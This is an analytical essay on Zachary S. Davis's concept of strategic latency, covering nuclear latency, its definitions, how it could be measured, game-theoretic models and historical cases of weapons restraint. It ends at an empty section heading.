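# Zachary S. Davis and strategic latency: the unused military potential of emerging technologies

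## What strategic latency means and how it grew out of nuclear latency

Strategic latency is the unused potential of a technology to shift the military or economic balance of power. For example, drug companies adopted small-batch chemical processing so they could make small amounts of a specialised chemical when they needed it, instead of storing large stocks of dangerous chemicals. Davis (2011) pointed out in *Strategic Latency and World Order* that the same equipment might let a country or even an individual make chemical weapons without the support of a chemical industry, and that small units are easy to hide. The equipment may look the same after its owner decides to make weapons, so outsiders may get very little warning.

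Security analysts call a technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. They also distinguish capability, which is what an actor is able to do, from intent, which is how far it wants to do it. Strategic latency is capability without enough intent to act on it. Weaponisation turns this latent capability into a usable weapon or military system, and the lead time is how long that takes once an actor decides to do it. If the lead time is short, other countries may face strategic surprise, a development that alters their security before they can respond adequately.

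Zachary S. Davis wrote an early article on strategic latency and edited or co-edited the three main books on it. He came to the subject from work on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. According to his biography at the Center for Global Security Research, the policy centre of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, he began at the Congressional Research Service, writing reports for Congress on the nuclear programmes of North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, Japan and others. He went on to work for the State Department, congressional committees and the National Security Council, and in 2007 he was a senior adviser at the National Counter Proliferation Center, part of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. At Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, he led the group on proliferation networks. As of 2024 he was a senior fellow at the centre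 and a research professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, where he taught counterproliferation.

The idea reflects that career. In 1993 Davis edited *The Proliferation Puzzle*, a book about why states seek nuclear weapons. Strategic latency concerns nearly the reverse question of why so many who could build a powerful weapon don't, and what would change their minds.

### Nuclear latency and the Japanese hedge

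Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them if it chose to. It comes from the way reactor fuel is made. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment removes the other atoms. Most power reactors use fuel with around 4 per cent uranium-235, which requires removing roughly 825 of them. Weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, which requires removing only another 167 or so. A country that enriches uranium for electricity has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb before anyone has decided to build one, and it can adapt the same kind of machines to do the rest.

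Plutonium offers a second route. A reactor makes it in its fuel as a by-product. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which the operator can then put into new fuel or, in principle, into a weapon. With either material, somebody still has to design a working device and fit it to an aircraft or a missile. But the material is usually the hardest part to get, and a civilian programme can supply it.

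Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department in the first Trump administration, called nuclear latency a continuum in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024). He also called it the default condition of the nuclear age, since almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to. He compared Germany with Iran as it stood in December 2024. Germany belongs to a consortium that enriches uranium, but few people worry about it. Iran worried him a great deal, partly because it was closer to a weapon and partly because of how its government had behaved.

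Some states may deliberately put a technology and its supporting infrastructure in place but stop short of military use, so that they have the option without alarming their neighbours. Davis calls this hedging and gives Japan as his example. Japan has plutonium, a civilian rocket programme and a spotless nonproliferation record, and Davis repeats the familiar line that it is "a few screwdriver turns" from the bomb. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a country with separated plutonium is still some way from having a tested warhead on a missile. He adds that few people would think Japan's plutonium has nothing to do with its idea of national security, whatever Tokyo maintains. He is inferring a motive, and the plutonium doesn't prove it, because a country that only wanted reactor fuel could own the same stockpile. More usefully, Davis thinks that whether Japan leaves the option unused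 may depend on whether it continues to trust the United States to protect it with American nuclear weapons.

Ford suspects that hedging also gives latent states a little deterrence, even without a weapon. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Ford hopes that Japan's tons of separated plutonium make Xi Jinping more cautious. The evidence is thin. Ford's main example is President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear facilities, which he attributes to Iran's closeness to a weapon, but a wish to avoid a regional war would explain it just as well.

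All of this is compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Davis sums up the bargain as access to the technology in return for not militarising it. So a state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection and come within reach of a weapon without breaking the treaty's rules.

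Ford thinks it "pernicious" to read Article IV as giving every country a right to enrich uranium, and he blames that reading for making the latency problem worse. The text gives his view some support because it does not mention enrichment. But that omission does not prohibit enrichment, and even on Ford's reading, a state that enriches uranium for its reactors under safeguards does not breach the treaty by doing so.

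### Beyond nuclear technology

Davis asked what happens when other technologies are latent in the same way. Much of what makes nuclear latency manageable is unique to nuclear technology.

Governments invented the bomb and had its secrets from the start. New technologies, Davis wrote, are no longer "born secret" in something like the Manhattan Project. They mostly come from private firms, and officials have to catch up. This weakens export controls, the rules on who may buy sensitive goods. Davis thinks such controls have worked fairly well, partly because buyers who try to get round them reveal something about their intent. That information is lost when a product is on open sale.

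A nuclear weapon also needs a rare material, which inspectors can weigh. If some goes missing, they are warned and can use the amount to estimate how long a bomb would take to build. Software and the computer-controlled machine tools that Davis discusses involve no comparable material. An inspector could visit a workshop every week and see that it was well equipped without learning whether it would be used to make weapons.

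Davis also expected proliferation to involve more than states. A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, ran a network that sold nuclear weapons technology to the governments of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Davis called this the Walmart model of proliferation and expected small-scale manufacturing to bring a "mom and pop" version, in which individuals and small groups could do without the middlemen. Diffusion and convergence drive this change. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it, to more actors. Convergence is the combination of several technologies into a capability that none of them provides alone. Davis noted, for example, that the old boundary between chemistry and biology had almost disappeared.

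He took this rather far in 2011, telling readers that they too could make their own personal weapon of mass destruction. He was half joking, and he had no example of anyone doing it with the new tools. Davis and Nacht (2018) were more sober in *Strategic Latency*. (Michael Nacht is a public policy professor at Berkeley and a former assistant secretary of defense.) They expected new technology to make terrorists incrementally more capable but thought it unlikely to give them truly strategic effects. They singled out nuclear weapons as the one potential game changer. Small groups are still part of the idea, but they matter much less to it than they did in the original article.

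Nuclear technology may also be losing some of its special status. Ford argues that enrichment and reprocessing are becoming easier to do and to hide, so preventing proliferation now depends mainly on influencing political decisions and only secondarily on denying equipment. Davis had reached much the same position about technology in general, writing that once everyone can obtain powerful capabilities, understanding intentions is the last remaining hope of preventing their use.

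The analogy with nuclear latency has a weakness, however, because analysts already know what weapon a latent nuclear state could build and what its effects would be. With gene editing or nanotechnology, they often have to guess at the weapon as well as the intent, which makes the lead time hard to estimate.

### The project and its books

Davis did not originate the idea. That credit goes to Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Livermore centre who also drew the project's graph of capability and intent, and to Larry Gershwin, the officer for science and technology at the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government. The project goes back to a meeting in November 2009. A National Intelligence Council workshop followed in November 2010, and Davis's article came out in the Winter 2011 issue of the foreign policy journal *Orbis*. (Some library records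 date it to December 2011.)

The work's origins affect how to read it, because the intelligence agencies wanted strategic warning, meaning notice of a serious threat early enough for leaders to act on it. The Center for Global Security Research has described strategic latency in those terms, adding that the agencies should also alert leaders to technologies their own government could usefully exploit. Intelligence officers need to know which idle technologies are about to be used, so a explanation after the fact of why some had lain idle would not be enough for them.

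Davis, Lehman and Nacht edited the first book, *Strategic Latency and World Power*, published in 2014. (The Department of Energy's catalogue lists it as *Strategic Latency and World Politics*.) In Livermore's announcement, *Laboratory publishes national security book*, Davis said its purpose was to discuss what emerging technologies mean for national security, with 3D printing, lasers and robotics as the main cases. The Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that hosted the launch, described the book as a collaboration between Livermore, Los Alamos and the National Intelligence Council.

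The 2018 book, which Davis and Nacht edited, was meant to sort the research into three colour-coded categories. Red covers what adversaries might do with a technology, white covers the historical and political background, and blue covers American efforts to put new technology to military use. The editors offered no comprehensive theory and doubted that anyone could build a model to predict how people will use technology for their security.

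*Strategic Latency Unleashed* followed in January 2021, with Davis as the first of five editors. It is aimed at a narrower readership, special operations forces (the small elite units that carry out raids and irregular warfare), and discusses how they should adapt to new technology. The book is 581 pages long. Friberg, who edits the website SOF News, counted close to 40 chapters by almost 60 writers, many of them technical or policy experts working with experienced special operators.

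Davis has also written about AI, including a 2019 study of how it might affect deterrence and strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no rational incentive to strike first or escalate to nuclear use. His most recent book, *Above Scorched Skies* (Davis, 2024), is a novel about a war that starts on land and at sea and spreads into space. In the prologue, he writes that the latency books previewed what is coming, "but we're not there yet," and that armed forces are still adding new technologies to old ones.

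### The changing definition

The meaning of "strategic latency" moved as the project went on. These are the three main versions.

| Version | What strategic latency is | What it includes that the others leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2011 | "a condition in which technologies that could provide military (or economic) advantage remain untapped" | Non-use as the defining feature |
| The 2014 book, as the Center for Global Security Research describes it | An "inherent potential" to cause significant shifts in military or economic power | The size of the effect, and potential that nobody has recognised |
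| Davis and Nacht, 2018 | The "Janus-faced potential" that most technologies possess | The benefits alongside the harm |

The small commercial drone, which armies have started using to drop grenades, shows how the definitions differ. Under the 2011 definition, that particular use is no longer latent because it has already been exploited. The 2014 definition focuses on the drone's remaining potential, including uses nobody has thought of, provided that they could shift the balance of power. Under the 2018 definition, the drone is as latent as it ever was, because it will always be possible to use it to film a wedding or kill a soldier.

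The 2018 definition is the least useful of the three for analysis because it covers most technologies, even a kitchen knife, and so cannot help an analyst choose which ones to watch. It does include the benefits of a technology, which matter to anyone thinking of restricting it. Davis seems to have returned to the stricter idea soon afterwards. At a panel in May 2019, which SMA's *Strategic Latency* (2019) summarises, he defined the term as the potential for technology, "new or old", to shift the global balance of power when someone exploits it. This wording adds old technology, which matters because a cheap, familiar tool in a new role can do more damage than an impressive prototype.

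The 2011 and 2014 definitions work best together, with strategic latency meaning as-yet-unused potential large enough to shift the balance of power. But neither specifies how large the shift must be or how to tell in advance whether a technology has any untapped potential.

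## How the concept is meant to work, and whether it can be measured

Lehman stated the theory most fully in his chapter of the 2014 book, where he treated latency as a condition, a timeline, a strategy and a goal. For example, a country that can enrich uranium but has no bomb is in a latent condition. The timeline is how long it would need to build one. Latency becomes a strategy if the government keeps that time short on purpose, which is how Davis interpreted Japan's behaviour. It becomes a goal if the government wants the option of building a bomb more than the bomb itself. Joseph Pilat, a nonproliferation specialist at Los Alamos, agreed in Davis and Nacht's 2018 book that latency "can be an end in itself."

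Inspectors can establish the condition by visiting the plant, and engineers can estimate the timeline, but the strategy and the goal are officials' intentions, which they cannot observe directly.

### Capability and intent

Lehman's graph plots intent against capability, with arrows to show movement. His examples include Japan, al-Qaeda, Sweden and Iran. Japan has a great deal of capability but shows little intent. Al-Qaeda has strong intent but little capability. Davis wrote that it tried to make chemical weapons in its own small production units, but that terrorist groups mostly have to seek access to the industrial capabilities of states. Sweden came close to a nuclear weapon and then pulled back, so it moved towards lower intent. Iran is the hardest to place. Its enrichment programme gave it capability while its government denied wanting a bomb, so its position on the intent axis depends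 on how far an analyst believes the denials.

Turning the graph into a score by multiplying capability by intent would be a mistake, because two actors with the same score can differ greatly in how quickly their scores could rise. In an invented example, an industrial state has a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.1, while an armed group has a capability of 0.1 and an intent of 0.9. Both score 0.09. If the state gets a new government that wants the weapon, its intent rises to 0.8 and its score to 0.72, perhaps within weeks. To reach the same score, the armed group would have to raise its capability from 0.1 to 0.8, which means building most of an industry.

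The group could take a shortcut by getting hold of a finished weapon or its ingredients. One successful theft could move it across the graph as fast as a change of government moves the state. Pilat thought no terrorist organisation had shown any meaningful nuclear latency, but he would not rule out purchase or theft.

The two axes also affect each other, because one country's gain in capability may increase another's intent. Davis thought an international environment that makes countries feel insecure would turn latent technology into weapons faster than anything else. He also thought a country that pressed its technological advantage could provoke a rival into acting hastily.

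### Lead time and warning

Lehman's point about time amounts to a simple condition. Surprise is possible when:

*lead time < detection time + response time*

The formula is a reconstruction, not Lehman's own. Detection time runs from the decision to build a weapon until outsiders notice. Response time is how long they then need to respond adequately.

Pilat's chapter supplies rough lead times for nuclear weapons, along with the signs that he would look for in each type of state.

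| Level of nuclear latency | Lead time | Signs of a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with little or no nuclear energy | Possibly more than ten years | Any nuclear work beyond medical and industrial isotopes; tests of high explosives |
| Significant but not high | About five years | Large research reactors, enrichment or reprocessing, especially if they don't fit the country's energy plans |
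| High, as in Japan or South Korea | Under a year for a few crude weapons, in the most advanced states | Deliberate efforts to shorten the lead time; related military exercises; new defences |

If outsiders needed one year to notice a programme and two years to respond (again, invented numbers), only the states in the bottom row could surprise them. If outsiders spotted the preparations before the government made its decision, detection time would be negative, and some of those states would lose their advantage too.

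Making the nuclear material is usually the slowest step in building a bomb, and a state can design the weapon at the same time, so the time needed to make the material is a fair estimate of the total. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. A state that already has that much can skip the slowest step. A military that wants a sophisticated weapon may have to test it, which adds months or years.

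Analysts have better figures for this technology than for any other, but Pilat still found abstract calculations "not particularly useful", because foreign help or a theft can completely invalidate them.

The condition clarifies one of Lehman's later arguments. According to the editors' summary, he argued in his 2018 book chapter on the Soviet launch of Sputnik that being able to respond effectively matters more than reacting to every advance that could become a threat. Faster detection requires knowing where to look, but a faster response helps even against a technology nobody was watching, unless the lead time is nearly zero.

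### States bidding for technology

On Lehman's graph, capability is something an actor has. Leo Blanken of the Naval Postgraduate School and the economist Jason Lepore modelled how states compete for it. They started from an idea about when to "plunge" into a new technology, put forward by Admiral Jackie Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy before the First World War. In *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (2011), they found that a state with a large lead should sometimes hold back its best technology.

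In an example with invented numbers, the leader could field technology at level 10 and the follower at level 4. In the next round, each can either improve its own technology by half or copy what the other has fielded. If the leader fields everything, the follower copies it and reaches 10. If the leader fields only level 6, the follower reaches 6 whether it copies or does its own research. The leader reaches 15 either way, so fielding weaker technology now gives it a lead of 9 in the next round instead of 5. The faster technology improves, the more a leader may need to withhold.

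That model assumes that states control their own technology. For Davis and Nacht's 2018 book, Blanken and Lepore wrote a version in which a private inventor sells to the highest bidder among private industry, the inventor's home state and a rival state.

The inventor chooses the size of an innovation, *a*, which costs *a*²/2 to produce. A state gains *a* if it buys the innovation and loses *a* if its rival does. Each state therefore bids the difference, 2*a*, though buying it gains the state only *a*. Private industry bids *a* multiplied by a random number between 0 and 4. The winner pays the second-highest bid, which is always 2*a* because both states bid that amount.

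The inventor's profit is 2*a* − *a*²/2, which is highest when *a* is 2. The innovation is then worth 2 to a state and costs 4. Half the time, private industry outbids both states and neither is worse off. Otherwise, one state pays 4 for a gain of 2, while its rival loses 2 and pays nothing. Both then end up 2 worse off than if nobody had invented anything, so each state loses 1 on average across the two cases.

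The chapter considers two remedies. One is to persuade inventors to prefer their own country, so that they treat a rival's money as worth only a fraction of its face value. The home state still loses on average if that fraction is more than a half, and gains if it is less. The other is to ban sales to the rival, which leaves the home state ahead by only 1/24. Almost all the benefit comes from ending the bidding war, and very little from the technology.

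Uncertainty about a technology's military value creates another problem for the leader. In another version, the home state is so advanced that the invention is useless to it but might help the rival. It bids anyway to keep the rival from getting the invention, and loses an average of 1/4. If the technology also leaks to both states whenever private industry buys it, the home state's average loss rises to 1, and the rival gains 3/4.

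Blanken and Lepore conclude that an open market in such technology is "inherently detrimental" to the leading state. That is too strong, because the result depends on the rival being able to bid on equal terms and on the home state getting nothing from its private sector except technology to buy. The model leaves out taxes, the pool of engineers and any benefit from one invention to the next. Blanken and Lepore acknowledge the last omission and allow that a large social value could justify the spending. Blanken and Davis are more careful in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, where they say that a thriving technology sector may be a serious liability for a country that can't make good use of it.

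To ban the sale of dangerous inventions, a government has to know which ones are dangerous, and if it knew that, as the chapter points out, ordinary export controls would cover them. The ban therefore helps less when a technology is more latent. Still, the model makes the useful point that a technology can cost a country a lot of money without ever becoming a weapon, simply because two governments suspect that it might.

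### Which technologies count

Daniel Tapia-Jimenez took on the question of how to pick out a strategically latent technology. The editors' introduction to the 2018 book credits him with five criteria and then lists four. His chapter has four, adapted from earlier work by Charles Weiss. (One sentence separates the "means" of interaction from the "methods", which may be where the fifth came from.) A technology can change:

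- what states are able to do relative to one another
- how they interact, including who takes part and with what tools
- what people believe, either about the facts or about what is acceptable
- what governments negotiate about

Tapia-Jimenez argues that a technology with at least two of these effects is strategically latent, because countermeasures are less likely to be available. His historical case is the submarine-launched ballistic missile. It let a country strike back after a nuclear attack, because the submarines were hard to find, and it changed deterrence by making mutual destruction a realistic prospect. He also applies the test to 3D printing, which can make complex objects without a specialised factory and could change who buys from whom. Governments know how to regulate a few specialised producers, but would probably find it harder to control design files that can be emailed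 across borders.

The test is too broad. A mobile phone passes easily because it changes what people can do and how they interact. Tapia-Jimenez says that the effects have to be meaningful in context, but then the result depends far more on the analyst's judgement of the context than on the count of effects. He also changes the test partway through. At one point he says that strategic latency requires combining at least two technologies and that one of the effects must be a change in capability, but he later counts 3D printing on its own.

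The missile is also an odd example, because the US Navy developed it to carry nuclear weapons, so its military use was known before it was finished. The criteria may identify technologies that matter strategically, but they don't distinguish unused technologies from those already in use. Tapia-Jimenez limits the criteria to "predictable" technologies, whose function or likely direction analysts can already work out, which excludes many of the surprises that intelligence agencies worry about most.

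His best example is the gyroscope, which began as a curiosity and was later used to navigate ships and then to guide missiles. No analyst would call a gyroscope a threat by itself, but governments control exports of some gyroscopes because of what they make possible when combined with other technologies. A list of latent technologies therefore has to include components, which makes it very long.

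### Too broad, or too narrow

In their chapter on terrorism, Davis and Nacht applied the balance-of-power threshold quite strictly, although the obvious complaint about strategic latency is that almost anything qualifies. They ruled out disruption that is costly but temporary. They also examined the small chemical reactors that had so worried Davis in 2011. They doubted that the reactors had any clear advantage over known ways of making chemical or biological weapons, and decided that they were not a game changer.

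So the concept can exclude things, including one of its founding examples. But the threshold is a matter of judgement, and a strict enough one could exclude nearly everything. Pilat doubted that many current technologies could match the nuclear revolution. The editors observed that, by his standard, cyberattacks would not count as true strategic weapons. Davis, by contrast, later broadened the concept by including old technology as well as new.

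### More latency, or less

"Increasing latency" is ambiguous. When Pilat says that Japan has a high level of nuclear latency, he means that it could build a bomb quickly, so more latency means a shorter lead time. But in everyday technical use, latency is a delay, so more latency means a longer wait. Davis used the word both ways in the same article. He described increasing latency in biology as something that many experts feared, using latency to mean potential that grows as technology spreads. But he ended by recommending that the world keep strategic latency "as latent as possible for as long as possible," where being more latent means being further from use.

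The confusion also appears in descriptions of the idea. Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies, Strategic Latency, and China's Rapid Rush Towards Innovation*, reporting on a panel that included Davis and Lehman, quoted a definition of strategic latency as an "inherent capacity" and then called it a "period". Lehman's distinction between the condition and the timeline can resolve the confusion if analysts say which one they mean. For example, "Japan's lead time fell from two years to one" is clearer than "Japan's latency increased", which could refer to either.

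### What analysts can measure

Davis considered intent the decisive axis, but it is also the harder one to measure. Blanken and Davis wanted analysts to pay more attention to adversaries' goals than to what a technology could physically do. They called technology-based scenarios useful thought experiments but a poor basis for policy. That is sensible, but it makes assessments depend on the evidence that is hardest to get. In his 2011 article, Davis asked what indicators would show that a latent capability was about to become a weapon. He mentioned the evasion of export controls but gave no general list. Pilat's signs are more specific, but they work because nuclear programmes need unusual facilities.

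Even nuclear capability cannot always be measured. Pilat thought that one or several large hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) could separate enough plutonium for a weapon each year and would probably never be detected. Outsiders would then not know the state's real latency, let alone its plans.

For other technologies, researchers have started to measure what they can. *Guns and butter*, a 2025 paper, uses more than 116,000 defence-related patents to measure how knowledge passes between the civilian and defence sectors. According to its abstract, no systematic measure existed before. Such a measure could show which civilian fields armed forces already draw on, and those fields might be a good place to look for further military uses. But it captures only knowledge that has already been transferred and patented, so it cannot show uses that nobody has developed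 yet.

### Whether any observation could count against it

Davis criticised Jared Diamond and other writers of very broad history for theories that were "logical but non-falsifiable", so that no evidence could prove them wrong. His own concept is open to the same criticism, because the latent potential has been realised if a country turns a technology into a weapon and is still latent if it doesn't. Gershwin and his colleague Frank Gac made the concept harder to test in their foreword to the 2014 book by describing the ultimate result as a shift in power. On that reading, nobody can be sure that a technology was strategically latent until the shift has happened, and a technology that has not caused one may need more time.

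Davis and Nacht avoided claiming too much. They called the 2018 book a "heuristic device", a way of organising research, and wrote that causation "remains elusive". They also let the contributors approach the subject as they liked, which helps to explain why Blanken and Lepore's bidding states and Tapia-Jimenez's four effects have so little to do with each other. Calling the book a heuristic is a fair defence, because a way of organising research has to be useful but doesn't have to be true or false.

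Some claims associated with strategic latency can be tested, even though the concept itself cannot. If insecurity drives countries to weaponise, then among countries with similar capability, the more threatened ones should do so more often. If technologies with two of Tapia-Jimenez's effects are harder to counter, then effective countermeasures should have taken longer to appear for them than for technologies with only one. The concept's usefulness could also be tested by giving two groups of analysts the same information about technologies as they stood in, say, 1990, teaching only one group about strategic latency, and comparing how well each group identifies the technologies that later mattered.

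## What the historical cases show about latent weapons

Davis built his 2011 article around the fact that many countries have been able to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and nearly all of them decided against it. This is unexpected if countries compete for power and nobody above them can enforce the rules, because they should then take up any weapon that gives them an edge. By his count, nine have nuclear arsenals. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close and pulled back, while South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they already had.

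South Africa doesn't really belong in the same group as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It built its own nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The other three inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Moscow still controlled their use, so they had less to give up.

How much restraint countries have shown depends on how many could have built a bomb. About thirty countries have nuclear power reactors, not the "scores" Davis cited, and a reactor alone does not provide material ready for a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are a better guide. The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark count 31 countries that have had nuclear latency at some point. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, so about two-thirds of those with the technology never did.

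### Restraint, or weapons nobody wanted

Davis saw the same pattern in chemical and biological weapons, although the technology is more widespread. Armies have used chemicals at various times and then stopped using them for long periods, sometimes centuries. He suggests several reasons, including cost, doubtful military value, international norms and domestic politics, but does not try to determine which mattered most.

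A country that rejects a weapon because it works badly is not showing restraint. One of Davis's examples is the abandoned American and Soviet effort to turn mind-altering drugs into weapons. In 2002, Russian special forces used a fentanyl-type drug against Chechen militants holding hundreds of hostages in a Moscow theatre, and it killed more than a hundred of the hostages. Armies may have left such drugs alone because nobody can control the dose. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans them in war because it covers chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation, although Davis wrote that it does not ban them.

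His older examples are weaker still. Leonardo da Vinci's tank went unrealised for hundreds of years, but nobody could have built a useful one without an engine.

Davis argued that latent capabilities stay dormant until political forces, above all insecurity, create the intent to use them. But he also observed that many countries that abstained faced serious threats, so insecurity can't be enough by itself.

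In Davis and Nacht's 2018 book, Pilat says he thinks the worst fears about proliferation did not come true mainly because Cold War treaties gave many states nuclear protection, and because governments decided that their own weapons would not make them safer. Ford adds that each superpower wanted as few nuclear states as possible and could coerce its allies into complying. Taiwan, for example, stopped its weapons program under American pressure. Ford believes such coercion has become harder now that alliances are looser and Russia and China support Iran and North Korea against the West. If he is right, some of the restraint that Davis found reassuring came from a superpower arrangement that no longer exists.

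### Terrorists and the warnings about them

Governments made the decisions in all of these cases. Davis's warning about small-scale manufacturing concerned individuals and small groups, who have no allies to lose and may not care about international norms, so the record of states offers little reassurance about them. Davis doubted that any form of governance could restrain a market in such manufacturing.

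Wes Spain was sceptical of warnings like this. In his chapter of Davis and Nacht's book, he examined two threats that experts had predicted for decades: terrorists shooting down airliners with shoulder-fired missiles, and terrorists using biological weapons. According to the State Department figures he cites, such missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975, causing about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. He found only two successful biological attacks on civilians by non-state groups or individuals since the Second World War. In 1984, a cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant food, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and injured 17.

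The missiles are an awkward example for Davis because about 70 per cent of the aircraft they hit crashed. The weapon plainly works, even if the mass carnage never happened. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks are a better example. The Japanese cult had skilled people, equipment and considerable freedom to operate, but all ten attacks failed.

Spain blames the exaggeration largely on incentives. Analysts can find plenty of explanations when an attack they predicted never comes, but they have none when they fail to predict one that does. They also tend to assume that the attacker wants to do harm and that the technology will perform well, and they pay less attention to the people who would have to make it work. Spain cites a review of the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war, led by a former deputy director of the CIA, which found that the judgements had rested almost entirely on technical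 analysis.

Bad warnings can also draw attention away from duller problems. In 2015, the US government's personnel office announced that hackers had breached its network and compromised the records of 21.5 million people. Spain quotes a critic who thought officials had been preoccupied with a "cyber Pearl Harbor" while neglecting basic security.

Governments may have prevented the predicted attacks by acting on the warnings. Spain accepts that they made missiles harder to get but says this cannot fully explain why so few attacks occurred. But he cannot tell how much was due to prevention and how much to exaggerated warnings, and a short list of past attacks is a poor guide to a technology that is getting cheaper. He acknowledges that biological weapons may develop faster than other threats, which would leave less time for a warning.

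Davis and Nacht were as sceptical of most other new tools terrorists might use as they were of small chemical reactors. They thought 3D printing could help terrorists make guns and replacement parts, but a nuclear weapon would still require nuclear material. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, would probably kill more people with its explosives than with its radiation. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 reportedly used Google Earth to plan the attack and stayed in touch with their headquarters throughout. That made them more effective, but Davis and Nacht did not consider it strategic. They reserved judgement on biology.

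They concluded that terrorists mostly prefer cheap, familiar tools, and that "chasing technology is a losing strategy." The first part fits the evidence well. But the September 2001 hijackers used ordinary airliners, and the United States responded with two long wars. Davis had cited the new Department of Homeland Security as a sign of how seriously the country took the threat. An attack's strategic effect can come from the victim's response, so analysts who review only the attacker's equipment will miss it.

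### Why access is not enough

David Chu pointed out in Davis and Nacht's book that the homemade bombs that killed so many American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were just mines. Chu, an economist who ran the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, argued that old technology used in a new way may be more dangerous than anything new. It can also be more useful. The AC-130 gunship, which is basically a howitzer in a transport plane, has been in service for a long time.

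Chu's best example is the Global Positioning System. In January 1981, the outgoing Carter administration debated whether to approve it. A participant told him that defence officials struggled to find a compelling military reason, and eventually decided that the new administration might as well have something useful to spend its money on. The officials did not see what the technology would become, even though they owned it and knew how it worked. An intelligence analyst watching another country's laboratories has much less information than they did.

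Even a government that sees the potential may fail to exploit it. Chu lists what the American experience in the Cold War suggests it needs:

- a good choice among the alternatives
- a workable idea of how to use the technology in combat
- reliable manufacturing
- a complete system around the new component
- the resources to produce it in quantity
- people who can use it well

Iraq had some advanced equipment in the 1991 Gulf War but could not use it effectively. An organisation's habits also affect how it uses technology. The US Air Force, for example, insisted that qualified pilots fly its drones, while the other services used enlisted personnel and more automation.

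The political scientist Michael Horowitz made a related argument in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to Blanken and Lepore's summary in Davis and Nacht's book, he held that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost per item and on how much an organisation has to change to adopt it. A cheap device that an army can issue to its existing units should therefore spread quickly, while an expensive one that requires new units, training and careers should spread slowly, even if anybody can buy it.

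A country can have a technology and want to use it but lack an organisation that can do so, which from outside looks just like restraint. This complicates Davis's account, because he explained non-use mainly by a lack of intent and treated access to technology as a small part of the problem.

Pilat took a similar view of nuclear weapons in his chapter of Davis and Nacht's book, writing that an advanced industrial base is neither necessary nor sufficient for building them. A poor state may build them with foreign help, while a rich one may choose not to. He also doubted that Japan would rush to build a bomb. It would probably want delivery systems, command arrangements and defences first, because a hasty attempt could put it in greater danger from Russia, China or North Korea.

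The editors took their nuclear standard for what counts as strategic from Pilat's chapter, although the chapter does not rank nuclear weapons against newer technologies. Under this demanding standard, only something comparable to the bomb counts, so strategic latency narrows back to nuclear latency and excludes Chu's mines, even though the editors used them as an example of old technology with strategic effects.

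### Whether latency pays

Researchers can also test some of these ideas statistically for nuclear technology, because they can count the plants. The studies bear on one premise of Davis's concept, that a capability can affect other countries before anyone turns it into a weapon, but they do not examine the broader concept.

Much of what the historical cases show depends on what counts as latency. In *Almost Nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) introduced a dataset of all known enrichment and reprocessing facilities from 1939 to 2012, with 253 entries. Because it includes laboratory-sized facilities, such as the Algerian one listed first, a country can appear in the data long before it could make a bomb quickly.

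In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark consider whether latency works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip or brings sanctions and preventive strikes. They compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence." They found no significant link between having latency and being the target of a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. They were also more likely to start disputes, which Fuhrmann and Tkach's work suggests as well.

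These associations don't prove that the plants caused the trouble. A government may build an enrichment plant because its region is dangerous, and get into fights for the same reason. Washington may also be reacting to suspected intent, since it treats Japan's plutonium very differently from Iran's uranium. An average that combines such different cases is hard to interpret. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) wrote that very little was known about nuclear latency, and that its spread might do both harm and good.

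Other researchers have found latency more useful. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argued from historical cases that countries seeking concessions from Washington do best at a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A country far from a bomb can't credibly threaten to build one, and a country close to a bomb may struggle to convince anyone that it will stop. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, extended the work to seven decades of such attempts and found that some states won concessions from superpowers but many others failed.

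*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways in which an unarmed state might deter an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb in response, threaten to retaliate later once it has one, or leave the attacker unsure whether it has one already. The chapter argues that latency can make a state safer but that the obstacles are serious.

Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attack fits Mehta and Whitlark's prediction better than it fits Ford's suggestion, six months earlier, that being close to a bomb was giving Iran some protection. Ford could reply that latency delayed the attack.

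### Keeping latency latent

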